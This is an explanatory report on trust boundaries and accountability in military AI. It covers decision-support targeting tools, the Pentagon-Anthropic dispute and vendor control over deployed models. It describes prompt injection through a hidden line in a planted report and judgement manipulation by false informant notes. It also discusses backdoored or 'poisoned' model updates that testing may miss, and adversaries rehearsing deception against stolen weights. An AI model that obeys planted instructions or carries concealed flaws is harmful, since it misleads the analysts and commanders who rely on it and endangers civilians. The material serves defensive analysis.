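# Trust and accountability in military AI: who must verify what before a system is used

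## What does it mean to trust an AI system with a military decision?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations and suggest what to attack. In most of these uses, the software is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a person formally decides. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven merges data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. Its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

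That is roughly 340 targets a day. At that pace nobody can retrace all the data behind each decision, so the people who decide rely on work done earlier and elsewhere by those who trained the model, built the system around it and tested the result. Trusting an AI system with a military decision means relying on all of that work, so it matters whether anyone has checked each part and who was in a position to do so.

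### Language models and agents

The newest component in these platforms is the large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude. It produces text in response to a request, or prompt. Engineers train it on very large datasets instead of writing rules for its answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts the strength of connections between simple processing units when the model makes mistakes. These strengths, called weights, hold what the model has learned. A customer who receives a model is essentially getting a huge file of numbers, with no line that contains a rule such as "rank a rocket launcher above a lorry".

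A model with access to tools, such as a database search or a channel for sending commands, can act as an agent, carrying out a task of several steps without a person directing each one. A judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes Claude this way in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Moving from a chat tool to an agent is a large step for a government. In DefenseScoop's *Transparency is key as AI gets smarter, experts say* (2025), Joseph Larson, who heads OpenAI's government business, spoke of a system that operates inside the customer's environment with "its own controls and authorities". The use of agents already extends to targeting. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports on one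 such tool and on continuing concerns about how to govern software agents.

### The parties

The developer is the company that trains the model. Google, OpenAI and xAI have models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes a fast-tracked migration of classified work from Anthropic to other suppliers.

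The integrator is the contractor that builds the model into a larger military system. Palantir is the integrator for Maven, and in March 2026 the US military was using Anthropic's model Claude mainly through Maven, according to Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. The Pentagon began building Claude into Maven in late 2024 to identify possible targets, track logistics and summarise intelligence, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Mail.ru's *WP*.

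The government both buys and tests military AI, and different offices may do the two jobs. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that under a March 2026 memo the Army manages all Maven contracts and the Chief Digital and AI Officer takes charge of oversight. The model itself is tested separately. According to the facts before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before it is approved for operations, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises that evaluation.

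The commander has the authority to decide. The operator works under the commander and uses the system's output. In targeting, the operator is often an intelligence analyst.

### Where the term "trust boundary" comes from

A trust boundary lies between any two of these parties. It is a point where data, control or authority passes between people or systems that cannot simply rely on each other. The term comes from threat modelling, a method in software security for finding flaws in a design before an attacker does. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes the version that Microsoft used. The engineer draws a diagram of the system (its processes, its data stores, the flows between them, and the people and machines outside it) and adds a dotted line wherever trusted elements meet untrusted ones. In the paper's example, salespeople's laptops send accounts to a company server,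 and the line runs between the laptops and the server. The server's designer then has to assume that the laptops might send anything.

Where a trust boundary lies depends on what the trust is for. Hernan and colleagues note that you may trust your dentist with your teeth but probably not with your spark plugs, and they call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective element in the diagram. The term has a fairly short history in the field's textbooks. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* finds no mention of it in the 2002 edition of *Writing Secure Code*, a clear definition in the 2003 edition, and the term "privilege boundaries" in a 2004 book on threat modelling.

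The line on the diagram shows engineers where to put their checks. According to threat-modelling notes from Tufts University, the usual checks are to establish who is calling and what the caller may do, and to treat incoming data as untrusted until it has been validated.

### One recommendation, from trained model to decision

In this invented example, an army faces an opponent who hides rocket launchers in and around towns. Its analysts receive several hundred reports a day, including transcripts of intercepted calls, written descriptions of drone footage and notes from informants. An integrator has built a tool from a developer's general-purpose language model, and the tool runs on the army's classified network. It gives the model the day's reports and standing instructions, then shows an analyst a ranked list of possible targets with a sentence of reasoning for each. The model cannot fire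 weapons or give orders. One morning, a warehouse at the edge of a town is third on the list. This recommendation must cross five trust boundaries, some before it reaches the list and some after.

1. From developer to government. The weights arrive as a finished file. The army cannot read in them how the model will treat an informant's note, and the developer has never seen the army's notes. A government tester therefore runs the model on sample reports and compares its answers with those of other models and of people.

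2. From integrator to government. The integrator wrote the standing instructions, which define a high-priority target, and chose which reports the model receives. Even if the model passed its own tests, the combination is a new system. Hernan and colleagues warn that threats often appear only when systems are joined, because the joining breaks assumptions on which the parts relied.

3. From the sources to the model. The warehouse rose to third place because one informant described crates arriving at night. The informant may be mistaken, or the opponent may have planted the story.

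4. From the model to the analyst. The list arrives in fluent, confident prose. The analyst can open the underlying reports, but the sentence of reasoning may not reflect what actually moved the warehouse up the list. An analyst who accepts the ranking without enough checking shows automation bias.

5. From the analyst to the commander. The analyst nominates the warehouse. The commander sees a nomination from a known colleague, and perhaps no sign of how much of the judgement came from the model. The commander can approve a strike, ask for more surveillance or turn the nomination down.

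### When nobody wrote the behaviour behind the boundary

Threat modelling was developed for software that people write line by line, where a check at the boundary can be strict. For example, attackers could once type a command into a web form and have the database execute it, an attack called SQL injection. Developers fixed this by passing input to the database in a way that ensures it is never treated as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A model receives its instructions and data as a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, so a job applicant can hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve them, and the model may comply. *AgentSecBench* (2026) likewise argues that conventional programs enforce the separation between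 instructions and data in code, whereas agents often rely only on wording in the prompt.

In the invented example, the opponent could plant a report with a hidden line telling the model to leave a certain site off the list. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes a second attack, judgement manipulation, which needs no command. An agent has to read data in order to decide, so the data can sway its decision. The informant's false note about crates is an attack of this kind, and a filter that looks for smuggled commands will not catch it because it contains none. Human analysts also fall for planted stories, which armies have long used.

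Experts disagree about how long prompt injection will remain a weakness. At a panel that DefenseScoop covered in September 2025, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, said he expected a solution within about three years. David C thinks there may never be a complete one. His view seems safer for a military buyer to rely on, because it is based on how the models work, while Clinton's is a forecast about his own industry's product. David C advises limiting the damage with ordinary code outside the model. He also favours giving a model that reads text from some party no more privileges than that party has. Under that rule, a tool that reads informants' notes should not be able to redirect a drone.

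Training also limits what an inspector can learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the inner workings of models are poorly understood and that pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict how a model performs in real use. In a hearing covered in NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), US government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. That argument is compatible with the testing described in the court record, because a tester can give a model a thousand sample reports and count its errors without knowing why it made them or what it will do with a different kind of report.

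### Why classified networks keep the developer in the dark

A company that sells a consumer AI product can usually watch how customers use it, collect the failures and train a better version. Classified networks prevent this because they are separate from the public internet, only people with a security clearance and a reason to be there may use them, and the prompts themselves contain secrets. The US District Court for the Northern District of California records as undisputed that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts or directly see how the department uses Claude. The parties disputed whether a developer can still access a deployed model. The department also cannot train a model on classified data with the computing power of commercial data centres, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted by Harper.

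In the invented example, the developer and the army cannot do each other's checking. The developer knows the model well but has never seen a real informant's note, while the army has thousands of notes but little idea how the model came to interpret them as it does.

### Trust, testing and answering for the result

Trust is something a person does, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing relied on. An analyst can easily rely on a poor ranking tool or ignore a good one. Confusingly, security engineers call a component "trusted" when the system's security depends on it, whether or not the component is trustworthy.

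Trust in a supplier is also different from the trustworthiness of its product. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded in the Anthropic case that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, but maintained that it could not trust the company to ensure the integrity of its models. In August 2026, the court rejected this as a ground for the government's measures. A related case is still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington.

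Testing can mean verification, which checks that a system meets its stated requirements, or validation, which checks that the requirements and the system suit the real task. Suppose the contract for the ranking tool requires it to place known launcher sites among the first ten entries on 95 test days out of 100. A tester verifies this by running the hundred days and counting the successes. Even if the tool meets the requirement, it may be wrong for the job. Only validation would catch the problem if the test reports all came from open desert and the army now fights in towns, where warehouses and launchers look alike from above.

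After a strike, accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Legal liability is narrower. It means that a court or another legal body can order a party to pay, or punish it, under a particular rule. If the strike hit a warehouse that turns out to have held medical supplies, the commander may have to explain the decision to superiors and lose the command without having broken any law. The contractor that integrated the AI system might owe the army money under its contract even if no one has explained the decision.

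### Justified confidence

The US government had a term for well-founded trust, "justified confidence", before language models reached its classified networks. The term appears in the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created. The report's chapter *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* opens by demanding that agencies develop and field AI with "justified confidence". The Commission took the term from an international engineering standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" and states that greater dependence on a system calls for stronger grounds.

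Confidence in a system is a matter of degree and depends on how the system is used. The Commission framed the question for officials this way: "In the given circumstance, how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" Modest evidence is enough if the analyst in the invented example uses the list only to choose which reports to read first and then reads them all, but it is far from enough if the army strikes from the top of the list within minutes.

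Speed pushes real systems towards the second case. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has said Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and Tom's Hardware also relays a report that one Army corps matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell with roughly 20 people. The two claims may describe different settings, but if 20 people divided the work of checking 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation.

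The Commission did not think there were yet grounds for such confidence. It judged that the testing methods for older systems could not provide them, that agencies lacked common measures of trustworthiness, and that AI would need "an entirely new type" of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It also warned that people trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others. In September 2022, the Army's research advisers discussed the subject at a three-day workshop, which the National Academies recorded in *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). Five years after the Commission wrote, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists the gap between test results and real-world performance among the main technical obstacles to managing AI risk.

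## Who can inspect, change or switch off a model once the military has it?

A test result applies to the system that the testers ran. If someone later swaps the model, rewrites its instructions or gives it a new tool, the military is using an untested system. Who can make such changes depends mostly on where the model runs. Some developers deliver a sealed copy that runs on a network they cannot reach, so they have no control over it afterwards. Others run the model themselves as an online service and can change it quickly.

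Different parties can control the model's weights, replacement versions, system instructions, filters, usage logs and tool permissions, and any one of these can go wrong while the others stay the same.

### The weights and their replacements

The developer trains the model, but whoever runs the servers holds the file containing its weights. On a classified network, that is the government, or a contractor or cloud provider working for it. The holder can copy the file, delete it or, with enough engineers and computing power, train the model further. An insider could tamper with the file. Checking whether it has changed since the previous day takes minutes. An opponent who stole the file could test planted reports on the model repeatedly until one made it remove a launcher site from the target list.

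Some of a model's refusals are also in its weights, because the developer trained it to decline certain requests, and the customer cannot switch them off. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a federal appeals court held that training such restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating the product.

The developer also trains any replacement, but a government with a sealed copy decides whether and when to install it. A reviewer can read which lines a patch changes in ordinary software, but two versions of a language model differ in billions of numbers, with no readable list of differences, so testers have to start again. The new version may do worse at a task the old one did well. It may also contain a flaw that someone at the developer, or an intruder in the developer's systems, planted there. Keeping the old version is also risky, because a trick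 that fools it once will keep working.

### Instructions, filters, logs and tools

The integrator's standing instructions, also called system instructions, are in plain language, so the government can ask for a copy and compare it with last month's. On a classified network, the developer normally does not see these instructions. A small edit to them can have a large effect. If the integrator of the ranking tool in the invented example widened "rocket launcher" to "any covered vehicle that could carry one", delivery lorries would start to rank higher, even though the model would still have the weights the testers approved.

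Filters are separate programs that scan requests or answers and block them or flag them for human review. Many are themselves small AI models, called classifiers. Whoever runs the servers usually runs the filters. Testers can check them by sending a mix of forbidden and legitimate requests and counting the mistakes. A loose filter lets misuse through, but a strict one may block an analyst's question about explosives during an attack.

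Usage logs record each request, who made it and when, and the model's response. An investigator would need them to work out, for example, how a warehouse ended up on a target list. If the military has a sealed copy of the model, the government or its contractor holds the logs. Logs usually fail because nobody reads them, or because they omit which version of the model and instructions was running, without which nobody can repeat the request.

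Tool permissions determine what an agent can do besides write text. The integrator and the network's administrators set them in ordinary code, which reviewers can read line by line. The usual worry is that permissions expand gradually. An agent that can only search reports might be allowed to request drone footage because analysts are tired of doing it by hand, and a few months later be allowed to redirect the drone. Each step looks small, but the testers may never have tried the model with all of those permissions. Withdrawing a permission is the quickest way to disable one dangerous function while leaving the rest running.

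### The court record on Claude Gov

Claude Gov is Anthropic's set of models for national security users. The Pentagon has used it since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. A year later, a dispute over how much control Anthropic had kept over it went to court. On 2 March 2026 Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, wrote a four-page memo to justify designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This formal finding lets an agency exclude a supplier from sensitive procurements. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain backdoors (hidden ways to gain access).

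The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had any technical means to access, alter or shut down Claude after handing it over, and unrebutted evidence that it had none. Anthropic's role in a deployment is to hand the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The model is then static, so it cannot degrade or change on its own. Anthropic cannot read the prompts or patch the model as a software company would. To update Claude, it would have to train a new model to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and cloud providers would first test that model as usual. Anthropic also told the appeals court in Washington in April 2026 that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

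Claude Gov has less protection than the commercial version of Claude, which has three layers. Anthropic trains its models to follow human values and intentions more reliably. The commercial version also has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov instead has only a limited monitor that records a risk score for prompts. The monitor cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores, so they are useful only if somebody on the government's side reads them.

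The remaining layer is the usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. For the Pentagon, it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court describes it as a purely contractual limit, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model, so it could object to a breach only after hearing about it from someone else. The record includes only one occasion on which anyone at Anthropic questioned a military use, when an executive raised it in conversation with a software vendor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

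This account rests on declarations by two Anthropic executives, the chief science officer and the head of public sector, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in appearing powerless. But the models ran on the government's systems, so the government was well placed to contradict the declarations, and it offered no evidence against them. Its lawyers relied on one of the declarations for a description of the Pentagon's own testing. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leadership would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in model updates.

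The government later dropped the claim in Washington too, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court there still ruled for the government on 25 September 2026, under a different statute. It relied partly on Anthropic's training of the model and its ability to offer new versions. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Neither court's decision depends on Anthropic being able to access a deployed model.

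The question is harder for new versions, which the government argued Anthropic might "poison" by building in a harmful flaw. The California court replied that the Pentagon decides when to deploy any future model and tests each one on the kinds of request it intends to make. The government had offered no evidence that this testing would miss a planted flaw. That was enough to settle the point in this case, but it does not show that such tests catch every flaw. Researchers have reasons to doubt that they do, because testing may not reveal behaviour that training has hidden. The court also remarked that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection.

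The events of that spring also showed that the government could switch off its own use of a model. Within days of President Trump's order of 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Office of Personnel Management had blocked its staff from using Claude, and the leadership of the Department of Homeland Security had called for firewall blocks. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave his department 180 days to stop using it. Blocking a chat tool takes an afternoon, but a model built into other systems has to be removed from each one and replaced.

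### OpenAI keeps its hand on the controls

On 27 February 2026, the day of Trump's order, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work under which the company keeps much more control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the models run only in the cloud, with a "safety stack" of safeguards that OpenAI runs and has full discretion over. OpenAI will not put its models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. It runs and updates classifiers to check that nobody crosses its red lines, which cover mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government on site, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.

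OpenAI amended this account on 2 March, and the page showed no further changes as of late July 2026. The new contract language prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The amendment did not change the cloud-only rule, the safeguards or the role of cleared staff.

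OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's, and that other laboratories have relied mainly on usage policies. The court record supports much of the claim about usage policies in the case of Claude Gov. OpenAI's account of its own agreement has had less scrutiny. It is a company announcement with extracts from the contract, while Anthropic's executives made their declarations to a court, where the opposing party could challenge them.

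In the announcement, OpenAI also doesn't explain whether its classifiers block a request or only report it, who receives the reports, how much its staff can read, or whether the Pentagon tests a new classifier before it goes live. The question of testing matters most, because updating a blocking filter changes what operators get from the system, possibly in the middle of an operation. Three days after the Pentagon reached its agreement with OpenAI, Michael wrote a memo objecting to Anthropic having this kind of power.

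The choice of cloud was not settled at first. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* cited a New York Times report that OpenAI was not yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses.

Two of OpenAI's assurances seem stronger than the arrangement can support. OpenAI argues that a cloud-only model cannot power fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model on the device. But a drone with a working data link could send images to a distant model and act on the reply. The link would add delay and an enemy could jam it, which rules out many such weapons but probably not all. OpenAI also says the classifiers will let it verify that nobody crosses its red lines. But a classifier works on text, and a request to summarise the movements of forty named people may read the same whether they are foreign officers or Americans. Cleared staff who know the context might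 notice the difference if they see the request.

### Signed weights, records of origin and zero trust

Some checks do not require the parties to trust each other. To sign a model's weights, the developer runs the file through a formula that produces a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the hash. The developer then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this file and that nobody has altered it since.

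The government can add its own signature. If the testing office signs the version it approved, the army can set its servers to refuse every other file. This addresses one fear in Michael's memo, an "unapproved, vendor-side modification", but only when the modification is a secret swap after testing. It doesn't address a flaw that was already in the file when the testers approved it. A signature on the weights also doesn't cover the system instructions, filters or tool permissions, so the check would miss the edit that moved delivery lorries up the ranking tool's list. A careful buyer would sign the whole configuration and treat a change to any part of it as a new version.

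A record of a model's provenance, or origin, lists the earlier model it was built from, its training data, who trained it and any later training. If researchers discover that someone planted false documents in a widely used dataset, for example, the army can look up which of its models were trained on that dataset. But the record is reliable only if the people who filled it in were honest, and nobody can predict from a list of datasets how the model will interpret an informant's note.

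Zero-trust network design treats nothing inside the network as safe by default. Each user, device and program has to prove its identity for every request and gets only the access it needs. In the invented example, the ranking tool could read the day's reports and write to one list. If a planted report led it to call the drone's command channel, the network would block the call. But the warehouse in third place would pass every check, because an authorised program put it there through an authorised channel, and the checks do not detect whether the model has been misled.

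Official approvals have a similar limit. Before the dispute, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, and Claude received high-level cloud security authorisations in June 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. These approvals are good evidence about the company and the security of the hosting, but they provide little evidence of whether Claude can distinguish a launcher from a lorry.

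### A developer that cannot interfere cannot help either

Shutting the developer out protects the army from sabotage after delivery, but it also removes the party most likely to recognise a failure. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic became aware of this and worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency, which could discuss the problem openly. On a classified network, an analyst who notices that the ranking tool misreads one format of map coordinates has to report it through somebody who may not pass it on, and the developer may get only a description, with no real examples. If no analyst notices the error, the developer won't learn of it. Misuse is even harder for the developer to discover, since the people who would have to report it may be the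 ones responsible.

A military that relies on a vendor-run service, by contrast, can lose access to the model. On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce reportedly imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic responded by shutting off access to both models, as Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt recounts. These were commercial products and Anthropic was responding to government action, so the episode is not evidence of sabotage, but it shows how quickly a service can disappear for reasons unrelated to its users. A sealed copy would have kept running. Having several suppliers reduces this risk, and by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight companies on classified systems. But a military that switches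 models in a hurry also has to test the replacement.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, so the supplier has no control over the army's copy. The army can study it, retrain it, remove its refusals and run it for as long as it likes. Its opponents can download the same model and practise deceiving it without having to steal it. Retraining the army's copy in secret would make that practice less reliable, but the army would then be using a model that nobody else had tested.

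A developer can be allowed to inspect a model without being allowed to change it, so the trade-off is less rigid than it appears from the two Pentagon arrangements. Anthropic had neither power under Claude Gov, while OpenAI says it has a good deal of both. The government could instead let cleared developer staff read the risk scores and a sample of logs on government premises, but keep sole control over installing new models and filters. This read-only access would still expose secrets to more people, and the developer's staff might be reluctant to report that their product had failed. It still looks like the better starting point for a military buyer, because the developer could notice problems but couldn't cause any by changing the system.

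The table compares the three ways of deploying a model in their typical form. A contract can shift some of the entries.

| | Sealed copy on a government network | Cloud service run by the developer | Open-weight model run by the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can see | Only what the government reports back | Requests and flags, as far as clearances and the contract allow | Nothing |
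| What the developer can change | Nothing in place; it can offer a new version | The model and the filters | Nothing in copies already downloaded |
| What the developer can verify | Its own test results before delivery | Whether use stays within its limits, where filters or staff catch a breach | Its own test results before release |
| What the government and integrator can see | Prompts, answers, logs and risk scores | Their own prompts and answers; the filters only if the developer shows them | Prompts, answers, logs and the weights; often not the training data |
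| What the government and integrator can change | Instructions, tool permissions and the date of any replacement | Their own instructions and tool permissions | Everything, including the weights |
| What the government and integrator can verify | That the running file is the tested one, and how it behaves on test cases | How the service behaves on the day of the test; whether it is the same tomorrow only with the developer's help | That the file is the tested one, how it behaves on test cases, and some of its inner workings |
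| What the operator can see | The output and whatever the integrator displays | The same | The same |
| Who can switch it off | The government or its host | The developer, the government or the cloud provider | The government or its host |

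## Who decides what the military may use the model for?

Once a sealed model is running on a classified network, the developer has little influence over its use beyond the contract. Anthropic and the Pentagon argued through the winter of 2025–26 over a few lines of their contract. The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, while Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions.

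### From a signed contract to an ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The government accepted the company's usage restrictions then, according to Rosen in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. The restrictions were already looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

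The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From 4 December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. On 15 January, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the department runs its operations.

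By then the Pentagon's demand had become department-wide policy, so Anthropic was asking for an exception. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025 (Department of War, 2026). He told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

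News reports had set out both positions since January, and the dispute intensified in February. A senior official told Axios that the Pentagon might cut ties with Anthropic (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*). The official complained that an Anthropic executive had asked someone at Palantir whether the military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and had implied disapproval. Anthropic flatly denied this. The court record describes what is probably the same conversation but does not name the operation or the vendor. It also leaves unclear whether the executive doubted the morality of the use, its legality or Claude's ability to do the job. Another official promised to make Anthropic "pay a price" for forcing a break (Fortune, 2026).

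On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

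Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called these threats contradictory, since one treats the company as a security risk and the other treats Claude as essential to security. Both threats pressured the company to give way, but they are hard to reconcile as assessments of one product, because exclusion would take away what compulsion was meant to secure.

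The Pentagon sent its "best and final offer" on the evening of 25 February, according to CBS News reporting that Common Dreams relayed. Amodei published his refusal the next day. In a statement that Fortune (2026) quoted, the company said the new wording had made "virtually no progress" on either limit. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. On 4 March Michael was still emailing Amodei contract language and said they were "very close", so the remaining gap in wording may have been small.

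### Two meanings of "mass surveillance"

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote on 26 February that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If the military has no interest in either, it is odd that the department would not promise to avoid them.

Part of the explanation is that the two sides used the same words for different things. In March, Michael complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its system, according to SecurityWeek, though Anthropic disputes parts of his account. Such collection is often legal. Amodei himself gave the example that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant.

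Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, explains how the government uses the term "mass domestic surveillance". When an agency gathers millions of Americans' records while looking for a foreign target, the government treats the gathering as incidental and applies the term only to wholesale searches of the resulting database. The government may also analyse data it buys, except for some mobile-phone location data. Parnell could therefore truthfully rule out mass surveillance as the government defines it, while Michael objected to a ban on mass surveillance as Anthropic defines it.

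### What the other suppliers accepted

xAI reached its deal for classified systems on 23 February and OpenAI followed four days later. Google extended its contract to classified work in late April. On 1 May the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced eight suppliers whose technology it could use for "lawful operational use": SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement includes no contract terms. OpenAI has published extracts from its own agreement, while the details of Google's come from press reports that rely on unnamed sources. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to "any lawful purpose".

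In a 6 July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, requested the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms were identical. She wrote that, despite earlier requests, the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the lawful-use standard.

| Supplier | General permission | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Control of filters |
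|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, position in February 2026 | Most uses | Excluded when fully autonomous | Excluded when on a mass scale | None that can intervene |
| OpenAI, published extracts | All lawful purposes | Excluded where law or policy requires human control | Excluded when deliberate, including with bought data | OpenAI |
| Google, press reports | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight | "Should not" be used | Google, which must adjust them on request |
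| xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon | Similar lawful-use terms, by press reports | Not public | Not public | Not public |

### What the published limits add to the law

No law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren's letter notes. The main rule is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A guest post on Astral Codex Ten points out that the directive does not define "appropriate" and that the Pentagon can rewrite it.

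OpenAI's contract builds on this policy by barring the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own wherever a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control of some weapon, this limit would no longer cover it. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the terms. The published extracts give that reading little support. They attach a date to Directive 3000.09, but only in a sentence about testing, and the sentence about human control has no date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are just part of the laws' names. The expert whom the guest authors consulted also doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. An unpublished clause could still show that OpenAI's reading is right.

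OpenAI obtained more on surveillance. Its original wording prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with existing legal authorities. The amendment of 2 March also covers personal data bought from companies. The law mostly leaves such purchases unrestricted, which is close to the gap that worried Amodei. But the ban applies to intentional and deliberate surveillance, so analysts who collected Americans' records while pursuing a foreigner might not break it. It also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids nothing the law allows. Warren asked the Pentagon whether the eight agreements permit incidental surveillance.

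Google's limits look weaker. According to Tom's Hardware, the contract states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In a contract, "should not" normally expresses an expectation, while "shall not" creates a duty. *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) quotes Alex Turner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, who called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Tom's Hardware also reports that the contract requires Google to help modify the system's safety settings and filters when the government asks. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

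People outside the United States get even less protection. Rosen observes that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of them, a practice that has long concerned American allies.

### The government's case

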